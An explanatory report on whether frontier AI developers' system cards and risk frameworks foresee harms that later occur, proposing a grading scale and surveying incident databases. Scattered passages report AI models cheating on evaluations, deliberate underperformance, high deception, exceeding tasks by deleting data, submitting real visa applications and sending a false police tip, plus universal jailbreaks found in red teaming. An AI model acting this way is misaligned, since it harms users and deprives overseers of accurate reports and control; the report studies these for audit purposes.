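# How well pre-release risk assessments foresee the harms of frontier AI models

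## Risk assessments before release and records of harm after it

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff list possible dangers, test for them and add safeguards. Most large developers publish part of this pre-release risk assessment in a document called a system card or model card. After release, outsiders write most of the records of what went wrong, including news reports, lawsuits and incident databases. Comparing these records with the assessment shows how much of the harm the developer foresaw.

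Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. The boundary is fuzzy. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets it at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, goes by ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, major advances in agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) even when only staff will use them, and smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly strong.

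### The steps of a release review

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users too much. Days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the checks the update had passed.

Review starts once training has produced a candidate model. Staff run automated tests, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, to estimate roughly how useful the model will be. Experienced model designers also talk to the model to catch what the automated tests miss. OpenAI informally calls these conversations "vibe checks". Safety evaluations check whether the model will help a malicious user and how it answers questions about suicide or health. If the model may be at the frontier, staff also measure whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

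Frontier models also undergo red teaming, in which people or other programs try to make the model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. They usually look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give help it would normally refuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations spent more than a month attacking the safeguards of GPT-5.6, a family of three models from the summer of 2026. They could see information that no real attacker can, such as the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the same attack succeeded on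 none of the tasks.

The last check is a trial with a small number of users. The company looks at how they use the model, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and which answers they prefer in side-by-side comparisons.

OpenAI has a written procedure for making decisions about the gravest risks after testing. Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee provides oversight.

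Outsiders supply evidence to this process but have no vote in it. Their access has grown. OpenAI has let some testers read a model's raw reasoning, which may show signs of deliberate underperformance. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on site.

### Which tests can stop a release

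A blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops or delays a release. In May 2025 OpenAI's blocking evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. After the GPT-4o episode OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement.

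OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability opens up a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must be in place during development too. A model that reaches the High threshold can therefore still be released. OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and released them with added safeguards.

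OpenAI uses the scores to inform its judgement. In biology, it ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a cut-off based on how experts perform. The strongest GPT-5.6 model scored 55.5% on 350 virology questions, above the cut-off of 31%, and 43.5% on a test of repairing published lab protocols, below the cut-off of 54%. The models cleared three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI treated them as High as a precaution. Three of the cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI labels "informational", have no cut-off, so a worrying score on them has no set consequence.

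Successful attacks by outside testers did not stop the release either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix those specific jailbreaks before the release, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

Biological and cyber misuse have had the most formal process because of how OpenAI chooses what to track. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A tracked danger must also have a plausible causal path, be measurable, be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. An engineered virus and a large attack on critical computer systems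 meet these criteria, and OpenAI believes that AI that speeds up its own development does too. Emotional dependence on a chatbot mostly does not, since it grows slowly and harms people one at a time. OpenAI removed political persuasion from its list in April 2025 because it failed these criteria.

There is a good argument for setting the bar this high, since the risk of a pandemic should be assessed before one happens. But a single death falls far below that bar, and OpenAI leaves such harms to the rest of its safety work. The company said in May 2025 that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the tracked risks.

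On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. The Astra finding and a security incident involving the company Hugging Face were two reasons for the wider slowdown. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

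All of that followed from the cyber rules, but at the end of September OpenAI stopped a release for a different reason. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception, and the model would also go beyond its task without checking back. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI had mostly just tracked such problems. This is a single case, and the public evidence for it is a company statement, but it suggests that the promise made after GPT-4o had some effect.

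### What a system card contains

Machine-learning researchers proposed short "model cards" in 2019, listing a model's intended uses and measured performance. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model. OpenAI discussed dangers such as false statements, disinformation, weapons, privacy and overreliance, largely in prose, with sample answers from the model before and after safety work.

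Formal risk levels came at the end of that year. In AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates the first framework to December 2023 and summarises it as limiting deployment by risk level. OpenAI (2025) explained before the Paris AI summit that, under that version, only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards could be released. After the Seoul summit of 2024, twelve companies published similar frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly rely on them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further document matching its practices to the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

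The GPT-5.6 card of 9 July 2026, an example of the current form, is 80 pages long and covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Roughly the first 32 pages deal with ordinary use, and include tests of forbidden content, jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors, bias, and whether the model destroys data by accident. Factual errors, which any user may encounter, take up about a page. Nearly all the remaining pages concern the tracked dangers and the safeguards against them.

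The statements in it are of several kinds, and an auditor has to read each kind differently. Some are scores on deliberately hard tests. In long simulated conversations about mental health, 99.1% of Sol's messages followed OpenAI's policy, up from 82.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.5. On self-harm, the figure fell from 86.8% to 85.6%. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average use, because its staff built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly. Other statements forecast rates in real use. OpenAI replayed past conversations with the new model, a method called deployment simulation, and estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy. Still others are warnings without figures, such as the finding that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT-5.5 does, for example by deleting data.

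The card also reports results of little use to its readers. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete alone, caught Sol cheating so often that it did not consider its measurement robust. OpenAI treats all its capability scores as lower bounds, since better prompting or further training could produce higher ones.

OpenAI keeps much of the assessment private. The card's section on safeguards summarizes an internal report and leaves out details that might help an attacker. A risk missing from a card may still have been in the internal report, so its absence from the card does not prove that nobody at the company had thought of it.

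### Late, partial and missing cards

Some models come out with a thin card, or with none. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven developers had published about their leading models:

| Developer and model | Document | Pages on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | Card, 122 pages | 36 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Card, 31.5 pages | 16 |
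| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Card, 17 pages | 8 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Card, 14.5 pages | 1 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Technical report, 22 pages | None |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | Technical report, 12.5 pages | None |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None found | None |

Grok 3 is the clearest case. xAI's February announcement of the model reported no safety evaluations, and five months later the institute could find no card for it. Google regarded Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" and put off the detailed technical report until the series became generally available, although people could already use the model.

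Updates to existing models may also be released without a system card. OpenAI writes cards for "big new launches", and it did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An auditor may then have only release notes to compare with the harm. The California act narrows this gap by requiring developers, from January 2026, to publish a report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model.

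### Harm after release

Hazard, risk, harm and incident mean different things. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose for a medicine. That tendency is a hazard, a possible source of harm. The risk combines how likely somebody is to be harmed by a wrong dose with how bad the harm would be. The harm is the poisoning itself. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, so it includes a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time. Organisations use these terms differently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks AI incidents, uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to harm, so it would call the wrong dose caught in time an AI hazard.

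System cards describe hazards and risks. After release, incidents and harms appear in sources such as public incident databases, news reports, court filings, and developers' own accounts of failures and misuse. All of these sources miss harm that nobody noticed or reported.

Comparing risk assessments with records of harm raises three questions. What share of the harms that occurred did developers foresee? Is that share rising as assessments grow longer and more formal? Once harms are known, do developers address the most severe ones or the most publicized?

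## Deciding whether a harm was foreseen

An auditor needs a rule for what counts as foresight before counting the harms that developers foresaw. A yes-or-no rule works badly because warnings vary in how specific they are. OpenAI discussed false statements in its system card for GPT-4, so in a sense it foresaw every case in which a user was harmed by believing one. A warning that the model might give wrong drug doses for children would show much stronger foresight, as would an estimate of how often it would do so.

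### Five grades of foresight

The scale below is this report's own, not an established standard. It starts from a short description of what the model did, who suffered and how, and in what circumstances. These elements follow a form that Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, which has fields for who may suffer which kind of harm, what has to happen for the harm to occur, and a sample prompt with the harmful answer.

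A coder, the person who does the grading, then searches the documents from before the release. The examples are invented.

| Grade | What the coder must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | No passage on any kind of harm that includes this one | None |
| Named in general | A passage on a kind of harm that includes this one, with at least one element missing | "The model may make factual errors." |
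| Specified for this model | A passage about this model that matches all three elements | "Asked about a child's medicine, it sometimes gives parents the adult dose, which could poison the child." |
| Tested | A result from a test in which the model could have shown this behaviour in these circumstances | "It gave the adult dose in 6 of 400 questions about children's medicines." |
| Forecast with a rate | A predicted frequency of this behaviour in real use | "We expect this in 3 of every 10,000 such conversations." |

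A harm gets the highest grade whose condition the documents meet. Two coders will agree more often if they also settle some borderline cases in advance. "The model may behave unexpectedly" doesn't count as naming a harm, because it is true of every model and every event. A test score, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's on self-harm, supports only the grade "tested", because it isn't a forecast. OpenAI's estimate of how often Sol would break the harassment policy counts as a forecast, since it concerns real use and later data could prove it wrong.

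"Tested" also covers tests that found nothing, including those where the developer missed the behaviour and published a reassuring score. The coder should note beside the grade whether the test found the problem, because a falsely reassuring score may mislead readers more than not mentioning the behaviour would.

The developer's response to a harm it foresaw needs its own column: no action, a warning to users, a safeguard, or a delayed release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 despite its own warning about unintended deletions. If a user then loses files, the foresight may have been good and the response inadequate. Combining the two would give a developer that saw the danger and went ahead the same mark as one that never thought of it. An audit that starts from harms that occurred also misses some of the best foresight, because harms that developers foresee and prevent never enter the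 records.

### How finely to describe a harm

"Misinformation" covers thousands of possible events, so a developer that lists it in its card will be right about something almost whatever happens. A more specific prediction, such as "deletes a user's home folder during a cleanup", covers few events.

Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, sorted AI risks into nine broad categories, including privacy, security, bias, and abuse and misuse, so that buyers and regulators could compare products. Because they designed the categories to cover all known risks, hardly any harm could count as unnamed under their list. Derczynski and colleagues consider such lists too broad for assessing a single use of a model. A false statement, for example, may be a high risk when someone wants political information but a low one in creative writing.

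Whether a harm counts as foreseen can depend heavily on how it is described. Suppose the card for a coding agent includes a warning that, when told to clean up a folder, the agent sometimes deletes the user's files in other folders. The card also lists a test in which the agent destroyed data four times in 500 simulated programming tasks, none of them a cleanup. After release, a user asks the agent to empty a temporary folder that contains a shortcut to the user's home folder. The agent follows the shortcut and deletes everything it finds, including the only copies of the family photographs.

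| Description of the harm | Best match in the card | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The agent destroyed a user's data. | The test on 500 tasks | Tested |
| Told to clean up one folder, the agent deleted the user's files in another. | The warning about cleanups | Specified for this model |
| Told to empty a temporary folder, the agent followed a shortcut out of it and deleted the user's whole home folder. | The warning about cleanups, which does not mention shortcuts | Named in general |

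The event and the card are the same in every row. An auditor who wanted to flatter the developer would choose the top description, and a critic would choose the bottom one.

It is reasonable to stop adding detail to the description of a harm when more detail would not change the safeguard. Here, a block on deleting anything stored outside the chosen folder would have saved the photographs, with or without the shortcut, so the middle description is detailed enough and the harm counts as specified. People can still disagree about how to apply this rule. To help with this, whoever writes the description should not have read the card, and the auditor should grade the whole sample again using less detailed descriptions and publish both results.

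Regulators have not settled how to decide whether a harm was foreseen. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to writing scenarios for each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models), but the number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate".

### Whose foresight counts

An auditor may grade the same harm differently depending on whether they use the card, the company's internal discussions or the published research of the time. Which source to use depends on the purpose of the audit.

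If the purpose is to find out what users and buyers could have known, only the card and other public documents count, because customers could not read the messages in which engineers raised concerns with each other.

Judging how well the company's own assessment worked, or whether the company is to blame, takes internal evidence such as full test reports, minutes and staff messages. Outsiders seldom see this evidence unless it emerges in a court case or the company releases it. Even the company may be unable to reconstruct what it knew. One reason the European Commission code gives for keeping records in advance is that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident.

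To find out whether anybody could have foreseen the harm, the auditor should search research papers and reports of incidents with earlier models, up to the release date. Companies that sign the code agree to gather information about systemic risks by methods such as searching the web, reviewing the literature and studying incident databases, so a signatory that missed a well-known paper on such a risk has a weak excuse.

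Insiders and outsiders also tend to notice different things. Sherman and Eisenberg wrote risk profiles of five AI products from public information alone. They could include facts that would embarrass the developer, but they recognised that developers probably knew more about dangers specific to their systems and had seen unpublished evaluations. It is best to record the three grades separately. If the card didn't name a harm that a paper had specified two years earlier, that suggests poor searching or poor disclosure, which averaging the two grades would hide.

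### Hindsight bias

Auditors know which harms occurred, and this affects how they read the pre-release documents. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in experiments he published in 1975. A medical journal reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. One group learned nothing about the result. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so most of them received a false ending. Among English-speaking students, the average estimate for a British victory was 33.8% for those who did not know the result and 57.2% for those told that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons across the experiment,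 students who were told an outcome had happened rated it likelier than students who did not know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts students thought important. Students told that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats than students told that the Gurkhas had won, who gave it little. This is a serious problem for anyone reading a system card after an incident. Once a model has deleted a user's home folder, a vague line about "unintended actions" looks like a clear warning. The auditor may then grade the developer too highly for foresight and blame it too harshly for ignoring a danger that now seems obvious.

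In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, which is close to an auditor's task. The increase was 8.7 points.

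FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to replicate this work, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no clear difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The wider evidence is much stronger. Roese and Vohs (2012), in the review *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on the bias, including studies of medical diagnosis, auditing and legal judgement. It seems safe to assume that the bias exists, but its size in an audit of system cards is unknown.

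Telling coders to be careful won't be enough. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warnings have no discernible effect, while helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might work. For an audit, that suggests the following procedure:

1. Freeze the documents. Coders use only the versions that existed on the release date, from an archive if necessary, because companies can edit a card later. Interviews come second. In a related study, people asked about their old predictions for President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union remembered giving higher odds than they really had to events they believed had happened.
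2. Split the work. One person writes the descriptions from the incident reports without seeing the card. Other people grade them without knowing which harms occurred.
3. Mix in harms that never happened, written in the same style and detail as the real ones. If coders find the invented harms in the card as often as the real ones, a high foreseen share means little.
4. Ask for an alternative. For each match, the coder writes down another harm that the same passage could have predicted. Roese and Vohs found that considering other explanations for an outcome can reduce the bias.
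5. Have at least two people grade every harm independently, and publish how often they agree.

Blinding works best for obscure cases, because most people qualified to read a system card will recognise the famous ones. A language model trained only on data from before the harm could serve as an extra coder, but researchers would need to check its grades against those of human coders.

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract risks from thousands of model cards and sort them into categories, and checked the results against human judgments. Its extractions agreed with human ones 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards, and its categories agreed 84% of the time on a sample of 50 risks. On a separate collection that people had already labelled, it matched 83% of the labels. Two careful people could also disagree about many of the mismatched items,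 because categories such as misuse and misinformation overlap.

Raw agreement can also overstate how consistently coders grade harms. Suppose two coders each grade 90% of harms as "named in general" and 10% as "tested". Grading at random in those proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. If the coders agree on 91% of harms, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

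### Reasonable foreseeability in law

The law has long dealt with a similar problem. In many countries, as Roese and Vohs explain, courts may judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted. The legal question is what a reasonable developer should have foreseen, whereas the five grades record what a particular developer wrote down. Harms that were reasonably foreseeable but not named in the card should worry developers most. Courts are also susceptible to hindsight bias, which studies have repeatedly found in judgements of defendants' past conduct.

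The EU AI Act makes developers responsible for some harms caused by other people's behaviour. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This definition is somewhat circular. *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage also published by the Commission, helps a little by referring to "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of a particular system's characteristics and use. That is closer to "specified for this model" than to "named in general". The recital also treats foresight and action as separate steps, requiring the provider to identify risks and then take measures against the known and reasonably foreseeable ones.

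The concept of "intended purpose" is typical of product safety law and is an awkward fit for general-purpose AI, as Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*. The law firm White & Case complained in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the definition of misuse does not explain whose intention counts. The Act partly answers this elsewhere by defining intended purpose as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

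Under draft EU guidelines, broad disclaimers don't narrow a product's purpose enough to take it out of the high-risk category, which includes AI for hiring, education and credit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) adds that a general-purpose system will count as high-risk if such uses are reasonably foreseeable from its abilities and the provider has not expressly and consistently excluded them. A use that the developer calls misuse may therefore legally be part of the product's purpose.

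Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also added a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban relies directly on foreseeability and takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

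A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Investigators can check whether the outcome is reproducible by trying to produce the material themselves. A successful attempt shows that the system can produce it, but whether anyone should have thought of trying before release is still a matter of judgement, which hindsight can distort.

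### The long-list objection

A developer that lists enough risks can claim to have foreseen almost any harm. This objection is largely right about the grade "named in general", because naming a risk takes little effort. Rao and colleagues found sections on risks in 64,116 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where companies and hobbyists share models. Of these sections, 96% were exact duplicates, and about 85% had no real content, mostly because the uploader had left the site's template unfilled. Frontier developers write far more careful cards, but they too can easily add a sentence about misinformation.

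Counting risks also treats them all as equally likely and equally bad, a flaw Sherman and Eisenberg admit in discussing their own profiles. A remote danger, such as a model acquiring resources for itself, then counts as much as racial stereotypes in hiring decisions, which they regard as an immediate and likely problem.

Auditors should also judge a list by what it rules out or ranks low. Suppose they check two cards against 20 harms that occurred and 20 plausible, invented ones that did not. The first card lists 100 risks in no order and covers 18 of the real harms and 17 of the invented ones. The second lists ten risks and covers 12 of the real harms but only three of the invented ones. The first card scores higher on real harms alone, 90% to 60%. But the gap between the shares of real and invented harms covered is only 5 percentage points for the first card, compared with 45 for the second,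 so the first hardly separates what happened from what didn't. The auditors should leave out invented harms that a documented safeguard would have stopped, or they will penalise developers for successful prevention.

Few cards rank their risks, so an auditor often has to infer the order. Decisions about which tests can block a release are good evidence of that order, and so are statements that a risk is low. The space given to each risk is weaker evidence, because some dangers need longer explanations. The tracked dangers dominate the GPT-5.6 card because of their potential severity, not because OpenAI expected them to be common.

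One occurrence of a harm does not prove that ranking it low was wrong. A developer that put the chance of a harm at one in a thousand may have been right even if the harm occurred. The ranking fails if harms near the bottom of the list keep occurring more often than those near the top, which takes a large sample to establish. Developers also should not shorten their lists, because they are unlikely to test for a risk that nobody wrote down.

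## Collecting the harms that occurred

An audit needs a list of harms to grade, and nobody keeps a complete one.

### Public databases

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses, is a natural place to start. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors review it before it becomes an entry. The standard of proof is low, because the database's definition, "an alleged harm or near harm event", includes unproven accusations (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

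The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI, so an auditor of frontier models has to discard many entries. Of five recent entries on its front page in September 2026, two concerned police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women. Only one named a frontier developer's product. It concerned a man who stabbed three small boys in Zürich and had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The stabbing took place in October 2024, almost two years before the entry. Because entries can appear this late, auditors should sort harms by the date of the event and treat the most recent year or two as incomplete.

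The nonprofit Globaïa, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries between May and July 2026.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Software compiles it from news articles. An event qualifies as an incident if AI directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. This definition covers events that few people would think of as AI incidents. One of the newest entries is a lawsuit in which Icecat, a Dutch data company, accuses OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its product database.

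A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also accepts submissions from the public. Each entry must involve a "sudden" event that has become public, which excludes harm that builds up slowly.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies cases from the AI Incident Database, so adding its total to the database's would count the same events twice. The tracker sorts cases by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. It also sorts them into seven subject areas with 24 subdivisions. This is useful for finding every privacy case, for example, but the tracker can't include harms that are missing from the database.

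Some large events are also missing from the incident database. Japanese and American share prices plunged on 5 August 2024, and the International Monetary Fund linked the plunge to algorithmic trading. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok found no entry for it in the database, as they report in *Bubble, Bubble, AI’s Rumble*.

### Records of developers, users and courts

Developers, unlike journalists, can see live traffic. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring. Fast classifiers screen messages as they pass, slower and more thorough ones re-examine flagged conversations, and other programs periodically search the logs. These systems mostly look for content that breaks the developer's rules, so they may miss a harmful answer to an innocent question, such as when a parent is given the wrong dose. A 2025 study that Sidhu and colleagues cite found that people, rather than automated monitors,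 reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI.

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review by Pratt and Tanjaya for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, found that developers of closed models (those that customers can use but not download) monitor for abuse but seldom publish summaries of what they find. Companies also collect user complaints through forms, email addresses and community forums but typically publish no summary of these either, so both abuse and complaints are hard for outsiders to study.

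Some developers publish misuse reports, which describe operations by hackers, fraudsters or propagandists whose accounts they closed. The developers choose which cases to include and can't report misuse they failed to notice. The reports also contain little about harm from the model's own mistakes.

Other exchanges are private. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though it is unclear how they use the agreement. In April 2025 the nonprofit MITRE opened a site where companies can report attacks confidentially, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

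Even a developer with full access may learn of a harm late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two episodes that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In the first, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In the second, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September.

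Both happened during testing, so a system card that describes them doesn't show that the developer foresaw them. For harms like these, the auditor should look at what the developer wrote before the test began.

Businesses that use AI also have failures they don't publish. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes a survey by the standards body BSI in which three in four businesses reported an AI failure within a year. Fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. Most of these failures were probably small, and few probably reached a public database.

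Lawsuits contain more detail than most news reports and can bring internal documents to light. But a harm enters this record only when somebody has a legal claim, a defendant to name and the means to sue, so some harms are heavily over-represented. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, covers a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. A complaint is also one side's account, so the auditor should mark its claims as allegations until a court or the defendant confirms them.

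### Who suffers in generative AI incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. The paper left out the OECD monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

Two of the researchers practised coding together on a random tenth of the cases, then coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident, they recorded up to two groups of victims, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. They also considered whether the most immediate cause was human or technical.

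| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Share of 499 | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and testing | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | A use the developer did not anticipate (6) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several failures. A lawyer who submits invented court cases, for example, has both relied on a hallucination and failed to check it.

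Human conduct was thus the most common source of harm, and most incidents hurt people who were not using the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. When users were harmed, the most common failure was hallucination. By contrast, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm fell on the person using the system and little of it was malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. That is plausible, but the earlier team used language models to classify incidents, so part of the difference may come from the method.

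The coders found only six incidents involving a use that the developer had failed to anticipate, but they worked from incident reports rather than system cards, so the low count isn't evidence of excellent foresight.

Many reports did not say whether anyone had come to harm, and for these the coders assumed the worst. For example, one report described a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered badly from it. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept only the two most severe.

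These rules suit a study of what could go wrong, but they would distort an audit of how well developers predicted harms, because a developer might be penalized for failing to predict something that never happened. An auditor would do better to label each harm as confirmed, alleged or unknown, and to calculate the share of harms that were predicted both with and without the unknown cases.

### Incidents in company filings

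Company filings are one possible check on the databases, because companies on American stock exchanges have to tell investors about important problems. Chincholikar and Chawla tested this in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (October 2026). They began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and linked 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company involved filed in the 12 months after each of these incidents.

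| Most specific passage in the filings | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Mentions only a resulting lawsuit, investigation or similar | 3 | 1.0% |
| Discusses the same kind of technology or harm in general | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general passages were often loose matches, and only 84 of the 278 covered both the technology and the harm involved. A second coder disagreed with the first about all three cases in the second row, so four is the most reliable figure and seven is an upper limit. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents that seemed to be missing and found that their search had overlooked nothing.

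Companies seem to report an incident in their filings when it leads to financial costs or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought homes based on an algorithm's output. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the 57 generative AI errors in the sample appeared in a filing, even indirectly.

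The lack of disclosure doesn't show that anyone broke the law, since companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. The sample also leaves out private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of it. Securities filings are therefore close to useless as a source of information about harms for an auditor of frontier models.

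Company filings show how easily general warnings spread. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) reports that 72% of S&P 500 companies called AI a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. Most of the filings in the 307 cases would rate no higher than "named in general" on the five-grade scale, even though the companies wrote many of them after the event.

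### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose the number of recorded incidents triples in a year. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, name three things that such a number mixes together. As a formula:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

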